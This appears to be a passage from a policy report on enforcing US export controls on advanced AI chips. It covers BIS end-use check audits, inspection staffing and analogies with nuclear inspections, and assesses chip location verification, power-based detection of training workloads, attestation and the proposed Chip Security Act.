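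The auditors also examined 157 completed checks and found that 111 had no shipping papers or evidence from the visit in BIS's case system. Specialists later produced documents for 79 of these, but for seven they could find nothing, not even the officer's own report. Supervisors sometimes gave final ratings without seeing the photographs. With chips, missing records would remove most of the value of a first visit, because the next inspector needs the earlier list of serial numbers to see what has moved.

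BIS also failed to act on some bad results and was slow to act on others. It is supposed to put companies with unverified checks on an internal watch list, which brings closer scrutiny of their future licence applications. It had not done so for 15 of the 94 unverified checks, and it took more than a year for another 23. In one case, an officer reported that a supposed customer in Hong Kong had not replied and had no premises there. The officer recommended a public listing, but nobody nominated the company, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover.

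A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), covers China and Hong Kong. BIS approved 642 post-shipment checks there over five years, and 99 were still open when the auditors looked. Nobody had carried out 23 of the 99, on goods worth about $1.75 million. Most of the other 76 had taken place, but specialists had not rated them or sent them to a supervisor, and half of these had been waiting for more than a year. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. The agency objected to the finding that its enforcement was inadequate, saying the checks were only one part of its enforcement, but accepted both recommendations.

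Even in the busiest of those years, BIS checked only about one in 8,000 shipments to China and Hong Kong. BIS replied to the earlier audit that most American exports, such as farm goods, are outside its control or pose no threat, which is a fair objection to that ratio. The same point supports inspecting data centres, where a few large orders account for much of the risk. But when the auditors asked BIS to work out how many risky shipments it needs to check, it refused, calling any such number arbitrary.

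### Eleven officers and how many data centres?

GAO found that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had no long-term workforce plan, though its funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between fiscal 2013 and 2024. For fiscal 2026 the agency sought 18 more export control officers and almost 200 agents, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025). The agency's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) requests $239 million for defence-related work, about twice the 2024 amount. The inspector general's staff say that Congress has since provided money specifically for more officers abroad.

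It is unclear whether BIS has filled the posts. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote that the Commerce Department had lost about 20% of its staff. That figure covers the whole department, not BIS alone. BIS says it is rapidly adding enforcement staff this year. Warren also complained that the average licence took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. BIS compares the 2025 figure with 60 days in 2024, which suggests that most of the slowdown came before the present administration.

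There seems to be no public count of the data centres that the remote access rule covers. The licence applications due by 17 February will give BIS a partial list that leaves out the operators most anxious to avoid the rule. Many of Malaysia's 117 data centres probably hold few or no advanced chips.

A frontier training run can finish in about 90 days, so regular inspections would need to be about quarterly. If two inspectors spent three days at each site every quarter, each site would need 24 inspector-days a year. By this rough estimate, covering all 117 Malaysian sites would take about 13 full-time inspectors, more than BIS had worldwide in 2025. If only 30 sites held enough chips to matter, three or four inspectors could cover them. The 18 extra officers would therefore be enough for the large sites in Southeast Asia, provided that BIS assigned enough of them to the region.

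They would also need the right skills. GAO found that International Trade Administration staff, whose main job is to promote American exports, had carried out firearms checks for BIS without guidance, so BIS could not be sure they were qualified or impartial. A trade official helping an American company try to win a data-centre contract should not also check its customer.

### The computers Congress wanted to count

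In the late 1990s Congress tried to remove the choice of which computers to inspect. It required the Commerce Department to visit every American computer above a set speed that had been exported to about 50 countries, including China, India and Russia. Congress's auditors concluded that a visit could confirm where a computer was but not what its owner used it for, especially if the visitor was not a computer expert. A skilled user could easily hide a forbidden program before the officials arrived.

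The threshold also became outdated. Ordinary business machines soon exceeded it, and the government had to raise it repeatedly to avoid sending officers to inspect them. The remote access rule's threshold could become outdated too, since reaching it takes fewer machines with each new generation of chips.

The old finding matters most when chips are rented out. An officer visiting ByteDance's Malaysian supplier could have found every chip in place and given the operator a favourable rating. To learn who was using the chips, the officer would have had to ask for rental contracts, login records and invoices, which officers checking serial numbers against a packing list do not normally do.

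### How China came to allow more checks

Under a 2004 understanding, American officers can inspect a Chinese factory only if China's commerce ministry arranges the visit. By 2022 the ministry was leaving requests unanswered for long periods. On 7 October 2022, the day it announced its first controls on AI chips, BIS said that if a government held up a check for 60 days, BIS would start putting the company on its Unverified List, which makes American suppliers do extra paperwork and stops them from using licence exemptions. After another 60 days, BIS could move the company to the Entity List.

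This punishes a company for what its government does, but it gives the company a strong reason to complain to its own ministry. BIS put 31 Chinese companies and institutions on the Unverified List that same day. It removed around 25 Chinese names in December after successful checks, and another 27 in August 2023. Russia kept blocking visits, and BIS moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List. Russian buyers had already lost most of their legal access to American technology, so they had little left to lose from being listed.

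Figures from the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General fit this account. Approved checks in China and Hong Kong numbered 84 in both fiscal 2020 and 2021 and 62 in 2022, then rose to 238 in the first year of the new policy and fell to 174 in the next. The auditors do not attribute the rise to the policy, and there are other possible causes. China dropped its pandemic restrictions in that first year, which made travel easier, and about 60% of BIS's funding increase since 2013 came in fiscal 2022 and 2023. The removals from the list are better evidence, because those companies had to pass a check to get off it.

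The threat of listing weakens if BIS stops acting on it. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General found that 29 Russia-related checks in fiscal 2022 were unverified, and BIS put none of the parties on the Unverified List. In 2023 it acted on only 8 of 65. Warren wrote in July 2026 that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since 9 October 2025, after adding more than 460 names in each of 2022 and 2023. BIS ended that pause for at least one data-centre operator when it blacklisted Megaspeed in November.

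### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared uranium in order. Iraq was meanwhile running a secret uranium enrichment programme, partly in other buildings on the same site. The inspectors checked the material Iraq had declared, in the places where Iraq said it was. The agency could ask for special inspections elsewhere but had not used that right to look for hidden work.

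After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors access to any place in Iraq. That June, a team followed a convoy leaving a military site and photographed enrichment equipment on the lorries while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Member states had given the inspectors intelligence on where to look, and they arrived before Iraq could hide everything. Few governments would accept such powers without having lost a war, so the IAEA wrote a milder version for other countries, the Additional Protocol of 1997. It lets inspectors visit places a country has not declared, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for a building on a site they are already visiting. They may also take samples, which can reveal traces of nuclear work after the equipment has gone.

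An American end-use check still resembles the inspections before 1991, because the officer goes to the address declared in the export papers. If some of the chips missing from Megaspeed's sites are in a hall that appears in no paperwork, no routine check will find them. But a hidden data centre is easier to find than a hidden laboratory because it uses so much electricity. A host government could give inspectors a list of the power company's largest customers and let them choose which to visit.

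### What an American inspector can do now

| Condition | Where it made the difference | In Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE |
|---|---|---|
| A record of each item | Megaspeed, where Nvidia's count showed a gap | Partly: American sellers can supply serial numbers, but later moves are harder to trace |
| Short notice | Iraq in 1991, and the New Jersey warehouse in the Gatekeeper case | Generally no, since officers arrange visits in advance |
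| Access to undeclared places | Iraq after the war | No, unless the host's own authorities help |
| A penalty for refusal | China after October 2022 | Yes, because BIS can cut off future chips |
| Repeat visits | Iraq after the war | Possible, but there is no public sign of a routine |

Singapore offers the most practical help. Its officers joined BIS agents for the June 2025 check at Megaspeed, where they also interviewed the chief executive. Singaporean officers investigating suspected fraud may also have search powers that visiting American agents lack. But Singapore uses these powers only to enforce its own laws.

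BIS got its best chance to inspect data centres in Malaysia in November, when it began to require licences for chips going there. As a condition of supply, it can now require buyers to allow future visits, give access to contracts and provide a list of serial numbers. Operators that bought their chips earlier have accepted no such conditions, and many of those chips will be useful for years. Malaysia is considering a law to monitor data centres, which could fill this gap if it let Malaysian officials enter a site at short notice and bring American colleagues.

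The UAE is harder to judge. BIS says its agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia impose strong security conditions, but the inspection terms are not public. Warren wrote that BIS had recently changed the UAE's status, giving G42 access to advanced chips without a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that the new rule in November restored licence requirements for several country groups, so it is unclear how much of that licence-free access remains. If G42 no longer needs licences, BIS cannot use them to demand visits and must rely on what the two governments agreed.

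### Why a host might say yes

The main objection is that governments will not let American officials inspect their data centres whenever they like. Tan warns that controls on cloud computing would make host countries lose revenue and relationships while extending American authority over infrastructure on their soil. If a host serves both blocs, its Chinese tenants will not want American officials near their machines either. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Tang and Tran (2026) make a similar point about China itself, arguing that closer monitoring raises fears of espionage and gives a country more reason to build its own computing capacity.

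Yet all three hosts have already let American officials work on their territory under the Container Security Initiative, which the United States began in 2002. American customs officers in foreign ports ask local officers to examine suspicious containers before they sail. Singapore, Dubai and two Malaysian ports joined. One of the Malaysian ports, Tanjung Pelepas, is in Johor, close to the data centres that worry American officials. The hosts' own officers open the containers, which meets much of the objection about sovereignty. In return, exporters' cargo is less likely to be held for inspection in an American port.

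The UAE went further to get nuclear power. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, it gave up the right to enrich uranium at home and promised to bring the IAEA's Additional Protocol into force. This allowed it to receive American nuclear technology, including some in the South Korean reactors it later bought. Singapore has also accepted the protocol. IAEA inspectors are easier to admit than BIS officers because they answer to an international agency. No such agency exists for AI chips, so the nearest equivalent would be a joint team led by the host's own officials.

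China's case shows that a government may agree to visits it dislikes when its companies would otherwise lose their suppliers. Malaysian and Singaporean operators depend even more heavily on American chips. Members of the working group that Tang and Tran consulted thought it "quite doable" in principle to make exports for overseas data centres conditional on screened users, approved locations and auditable compliance. After a refusal, the operator would then lose its next delivery, and the host government would not have to change its laws.

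The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also made it easier for data centres to get chips if they accept scrutiny. Under its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), the American government vets an operator in advance. An approved operator could then receive chips under a general authorisation instead of many separate licences, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*. BIS modelled this on an older scheme that let foreign-owned chip factories in China receive equipment without individual licences. In September 2025 BIS revoked the factories' authorisations, calling the arrangement a loophole.

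A host that remembers this may doubt that consenting is worthwhile if the next administration can withdraw the reward. BIS could address this concern by writing the exchange into an agreement between governments, with a fixed term and notice before either side ends it. Singapore is already asking Washington for "trusted access" for its companies. In return for faster licences, it could let its own officers and BIS's jointly visit any large data centre that either side names, at 24 hours' notice.

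## Tests of chip tracking and workload monitoring

An inspection shows where chips were on the day of the visit. Newer tools could monitor chips between visits by checking where they are, what kind of work they are doing or which software they run. Nvidia has put one such tool into data centres. Researchers have tested others on a few chips or in simulations, and the most ambitious exist only as designs.

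### Distance from delay

GPS is a poor way to locate a chip because its signals are easy to fake and often can't get through a data centre's walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. In 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposed instead timing how long the chip takes to reply to a message.

A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into it and sends it back. The signature proves which chip answered, and the random number rules out a recording. The landmark also times the exchange. Signals in fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so:

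maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

A 10-millisecond round trip means at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the landmark.

For a chip in Johor and a landmark in Singapore, this is enough to rule out China. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is almost 2,000 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds, and one from Shenzhen would take about 26. But the 1,000 km circle also contains Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta, so an unlicensed transfer from Johor to Indonesia could go unnoticed. If the nearest landmark were in Tokyo, a chip in Johor would take more than 50 milliseconds to reply, which would not rule out China.

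Internet traffic seldom takes the shortest path. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists indirect routes and congestion among the reasons network delay is a rough guide to distance. Both make a chip look farther away than it is, so an honest operator may fail the test. An operator can also add delay on purpose, but this only makes the chip's location uncertain.

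Making a chip look closer is much harder. If a device in Johor forwarded the landmark's request to a chip in Shenzhen, it would have to wait for the answer, and the delay would reveal the relay. The device could answer in time only if it held the chip's secret key. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, also warn that a smuggler could use fast private lines or take over a landmark. Private lines could help if officials have assumed that every signal takes the usual detours. But even at the full speed of light, a signal can travel only 1,500 km each way in a 10-millisecond round trip, which is not far enough to reach Hainan.

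### Accuracy on real machines

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) tested the timing method on rented servers. It used public measuring devices around the world as landmarks and checked whether the results could rule out 11 false locations.

| Test | Landmarks used | Tightest limit from one landmark | Result | False locations ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
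| Nvidia B200 | 168 | 79 km | Within 44 km of the claimed site | 11 of 11 |
| Nvidia V100 | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km of the claimed site | 11 of 11 |
| Sparser test, server in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | Right continent only | 9 of 11 |

The sparser test could not tell Sofia from Reykjavik. A limit of 3,168 km around Johor would include Shenzhen, so a sparse network of landmarks could not confirm that a chip in Johor is outside China, which is what Washington most wants to know. The B200 result of 44 km would easily be accurate enough for that, but it is too coarse to tell Johor Bahru from Singapore. All these figures come from hosts that were not trying to cheat.

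Alpay and Alpay identified each chip by the pattern in how long its parts took to fetch data from memory. They did not rely on the chips signing their replies, because many rented chips give the customer no access to a signing key. The timing pattern stayed stable through six hours at full load and distinguished two chips every time. The two chips were different products, which makes them easier to tell apart, but Alpay and Alpay cite earlier work as evidence that chips of the same model can also be distinguished.

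Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. At the price of ByteDance's Malaysian order, $12.5 million would buy only about 180 B200s.

The main gap is that a chip can't respond to a timing check until someone installs it and connects it to a network. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that timing checks are feasible and would generate leads, but that their shortcomings have had too little attention. It recommends following up with physical inspections. A chip that never comes online may be in a warehouse in Penang or running in Shenzhen without an internet connection. A central record with a deadline for each chip's first response would at least show which chips were overdue.

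Avellar and Grunewald propose asking owners of stored chips to send a few, chosen at random by serial number, to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. The sample can be small. If the 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed's sites had really left the region, 37% of Megaspeed's imports would have been missing, and a request for ten chips would have had a 99% chance of including at least one missing chip. BIS does not yet do this, and embassy staff would need training to recognise replicas.

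### What is already in use

In December 2025 Nvidia described an optional program that customers could install to monitor their chips' power use, performance and errors. Reuters reported that it could also estimate location from the delay between a customer's machines and Nvidia's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* reported that the estimate was about as accurate as locating a machine by its internet address. That should usually be enough to tell Malaysia from China.

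The program, now called Fleet Intelligence, is no longer optional for some cloud companies. In November 2026 Southeast Asian cloud companies had to join it to qualify as official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The software then covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, a modest number given that Nvidia had found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites alone.

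Neither Nvidia nor BIS appears to have published how many misplaced chips the software has found, so there is no public track record yet. The software should make some known tricks harder, since the dummy servers that allegedly fooled Supermicro's auditors could not have produced digital signatures. But customers install it on their own machines, and nobody who has smuggled a chip will install it. Officials would therefore have to notice which chips were not reporting.

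American officials have also hidden tracking devices in servers they considered at high risk of diversion, partly to build criminal cases, according to an August 2025 Reuters report cited in SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025). Unlike timing checks, trackers work while a server is in transit. But they help only with shipments that officials already suspect, and smugglers who repack servers, as Company-1's logistics firm allegedly did, may find them. There seem to be no public figures on how many trackers reached China.

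### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill pending in Congress, would require some form of checking for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. By mid-November it was one of three chip-security bills that might go into the annual defence bill, whose final text is due in December.

Under the committee's version, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that could reliably show whether a chip had been diverted. The department could choose timing checks, periodic on-site audits or statements by the companies. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" does not mean random or unannounced, so an operator could tidy up before an audit. The objection is sound, and Company-1 allegedly did this. If Commerce chose statements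 or announced audits, the act would add little to what BIS already does.

The requirement would apply to chips that are exported, reexported or transferred within a country. It would therefore seem to exclude chips that stay where they are, including most of those already running in Johor.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said that when he talked privately with Nvidia's staff, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing, but its new requirement for neoclouds makes it hard to argue that tracking can't work. It is still unclear how well it would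 work against someone determined to cheat.

### Telling training from other work

The remote access rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models, but a location check can't show whether chips are being used for training. Without looking at customers' data, an operator can still see how much power their chips draw, how much traffic they send and how long their jobs last.

Power use helps identify training because the chips in a training run work in step, repeatedly calculating, exchanging results and adjusting the model together. Training typically keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), but the whole site's draw can fall to 20–25% of its full level within seconds when the chips pause together. Power use for inference, the work of answering users' requests, rises and falls irregularly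 with demand.

Companies plan power supplies differently for training and inference. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of data centres in which training left about 3% of the power supply spare at peak demand, while inference left about 21%.

Network traffic is a similar clue, even if the customer encrypts it. Training produces heavy, regular traffic between chips and very little to the outside world, since the customer only starts the job and collects the results. A chatbot service exchanges a constant stream of small messages with its users. Job length is the weakest of the three clues on its own, because a chatbot can also run on the same chips for months, but it is more useful for keeping the running total of computing that Egan and Heim proposed.

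The best published measurements come from Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They clipped a current probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and took 930 five-second recordings, at ten million readings a second, while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Software sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not been trained on. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.955 out of 1. The clearest sign of training was the moment when the program updates the model's parameters.

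A 3% error rate matters more when training is rare. Suppose an operator has 100 large customers, five of whom are training models, and the software makes mistakes equally often in every category. It would probably flag all five, along with about three of the other 95, so more than a third of the alarms would be false. That is tolerable if an alarm only leads to questions. Longer recordings would average out random errors, but they wouldn't help with an unusual program that always looks like training.

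Gargiulo and Kulp then tested for operators who try to pass training off as inference, recording another 680 samples under four kinds of disguise. The 97% figure applies to undisguised work, so it overstates what a regulator could expect from a customer trying to hide training. Disguise usually wastes power or time, because the chips have to keep up a false pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) treats concealment this way and calculates what an operator would have to sacrifice to defeat the detector. That work covers whole data centres, where several jobs overlap and a meter records only the total, and it relies on simulated power data. It also acknowledges that some other loads resemble training.

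*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines another approach, in which customers must declare what they are running and an inspector tests the declaration. The inspector only has to judge whether the power use fits the declared program, not recognise every possible program. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a declaration would appear false if the declared job ran more slowly than it should or the chips used more power than it needed. The paper also proposes devices that sample the traffic between servers. Regulators have not adopted either method.

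The distinction between training and inference is also becoming less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may become too similar for classifiers to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model spends much of its time generating answers, as it would for a user, before learning from them. Reinforcement learning accounts for a growing share of frontier models' capability, so a classifier that looks for traditional training could miss the most valuable work.

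BIS could use a reliable workload classifier now, because its exemption for commercial recommender systems depends on what the customer runs. But recommender systems need training too, and Gargiulo and Kulp's AI examples were all language models. Their results don't show whether power draw could distinguish a shop's recommender system from a chatbot.

### Proving what software a chip runs

Remote attestation lets a chip prove to a distant computer that it is genuine and that nobody has altered its basic software. The chip signs a digital summary of its firmware and settings, and a server compares the summary with the values the manufacturer expects.

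Companies can already run this check with Nvidia's free Fleet Intelligence program, either daily or on request. It works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin families but not on the older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, the models that the Gatekeeper smugglers bought.

The check covers the chip's own software but not the program a customer loads onto it, so a chip would pass whether it was training a restricted model or forecasting the weather.

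Proposals for proving more than this are mostly at the design stage. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-resistant device, attached to each chip, that could report facts about the chip's use and location. It could confirm that the chip is in a permitted area without revealing where. Such devices might eventually confirm that a cluster had not carried out a large training run, but this would require new hardware, and data centres would still be full of old chips. Even the simpler step of trusting chips to report on themselves may require new ones, because the H100's protection against reinstalling old firmware may not be secure enough, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

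### The objections

Opponents of tracking say that it would weaken security. In August 2025 Nvidia argued that "kill switches", which would let someone disable a chip remotely, would give hackers a way in, and that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). This argument is strong against kill switches but much weaker against timing checks, which need only a signed reply and give nobody control of the chip. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign group's defence of the bill, points out that the bill's text says it must not be read as requiring a kill switch. Any new software can contain flaws, but Nvidia has published the code of its monitoring program so that customers can examine it.

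Privacy is a stronger objection to Nvidia's tool than to the timing method. A bare timing check reveals roughly where a chip is and nothing about the data on it. Fleet Intelligence also sends Nvidia figures on chip usage, power consumption and failure rates, which a cloud company might reasonably regard as commercial secrets. Detailed power recordings could reveal more. CSET recommends that an independent body certified by BIS run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest. This would also address the awkward present arrangement, in which the company that sells the chips also checks whether they have been diverted.

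China already distrusts American chips. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025. The regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. Nvidia denies that its chips have such features. Its current tool is software that the customer installs, but that may not reassure Beijing, and a legal requirement to track chips would make the accusation easier to believe.

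Tracking might lead customers to buy from someone else. If only Nvidia required it, an operator could turn to another American designer, which is a good reason to require tracking by law for all of them. Switching to Huawei's chips is legally risky and could lose an operator its American customers, so the threat to switch is weak for now, but it will grow as Chinese chips improve. Such a switch is also partly the aim of the controls, because a Chinese company that refuses trackable American chips has to train on worse ones.

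Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale, because chips sit inside servers, often in opaque arrangements, and a location means little without context. The claim about scale looks too strong now that Nvidia's software covers 100,000 chips, but the article is right that location data means little without context. This is the biggest limitation of all these tools.

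### The customer remains unknown

None of these tools shows who the customer is. If the Malaysian data centre in the suitcase case had used them all, location checks would have placed every chip in the right country, attestation would have confirmed that the chips were genuine and unaltered, and a power monitor would probably have detected that a model was being trained. That reading would have been accurate, but it would have been the same for a Malaysian university training a model. The contract would still have named only the Kuala Lumpur company.

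The tools can help operators decide which customers' identities to check more closely. If a customer says it runs an online shop but its chips behave like a training cluster for two months, the operator has a reason to ask who is paying. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest auditing how much computing power a cloud operator has supplied to each customer. Such an audit could compare the operator's invoices with the chips' usage records, which would expose capacity the operator left off its books. The auditor would still have to find out who was behind each name on the invoices.
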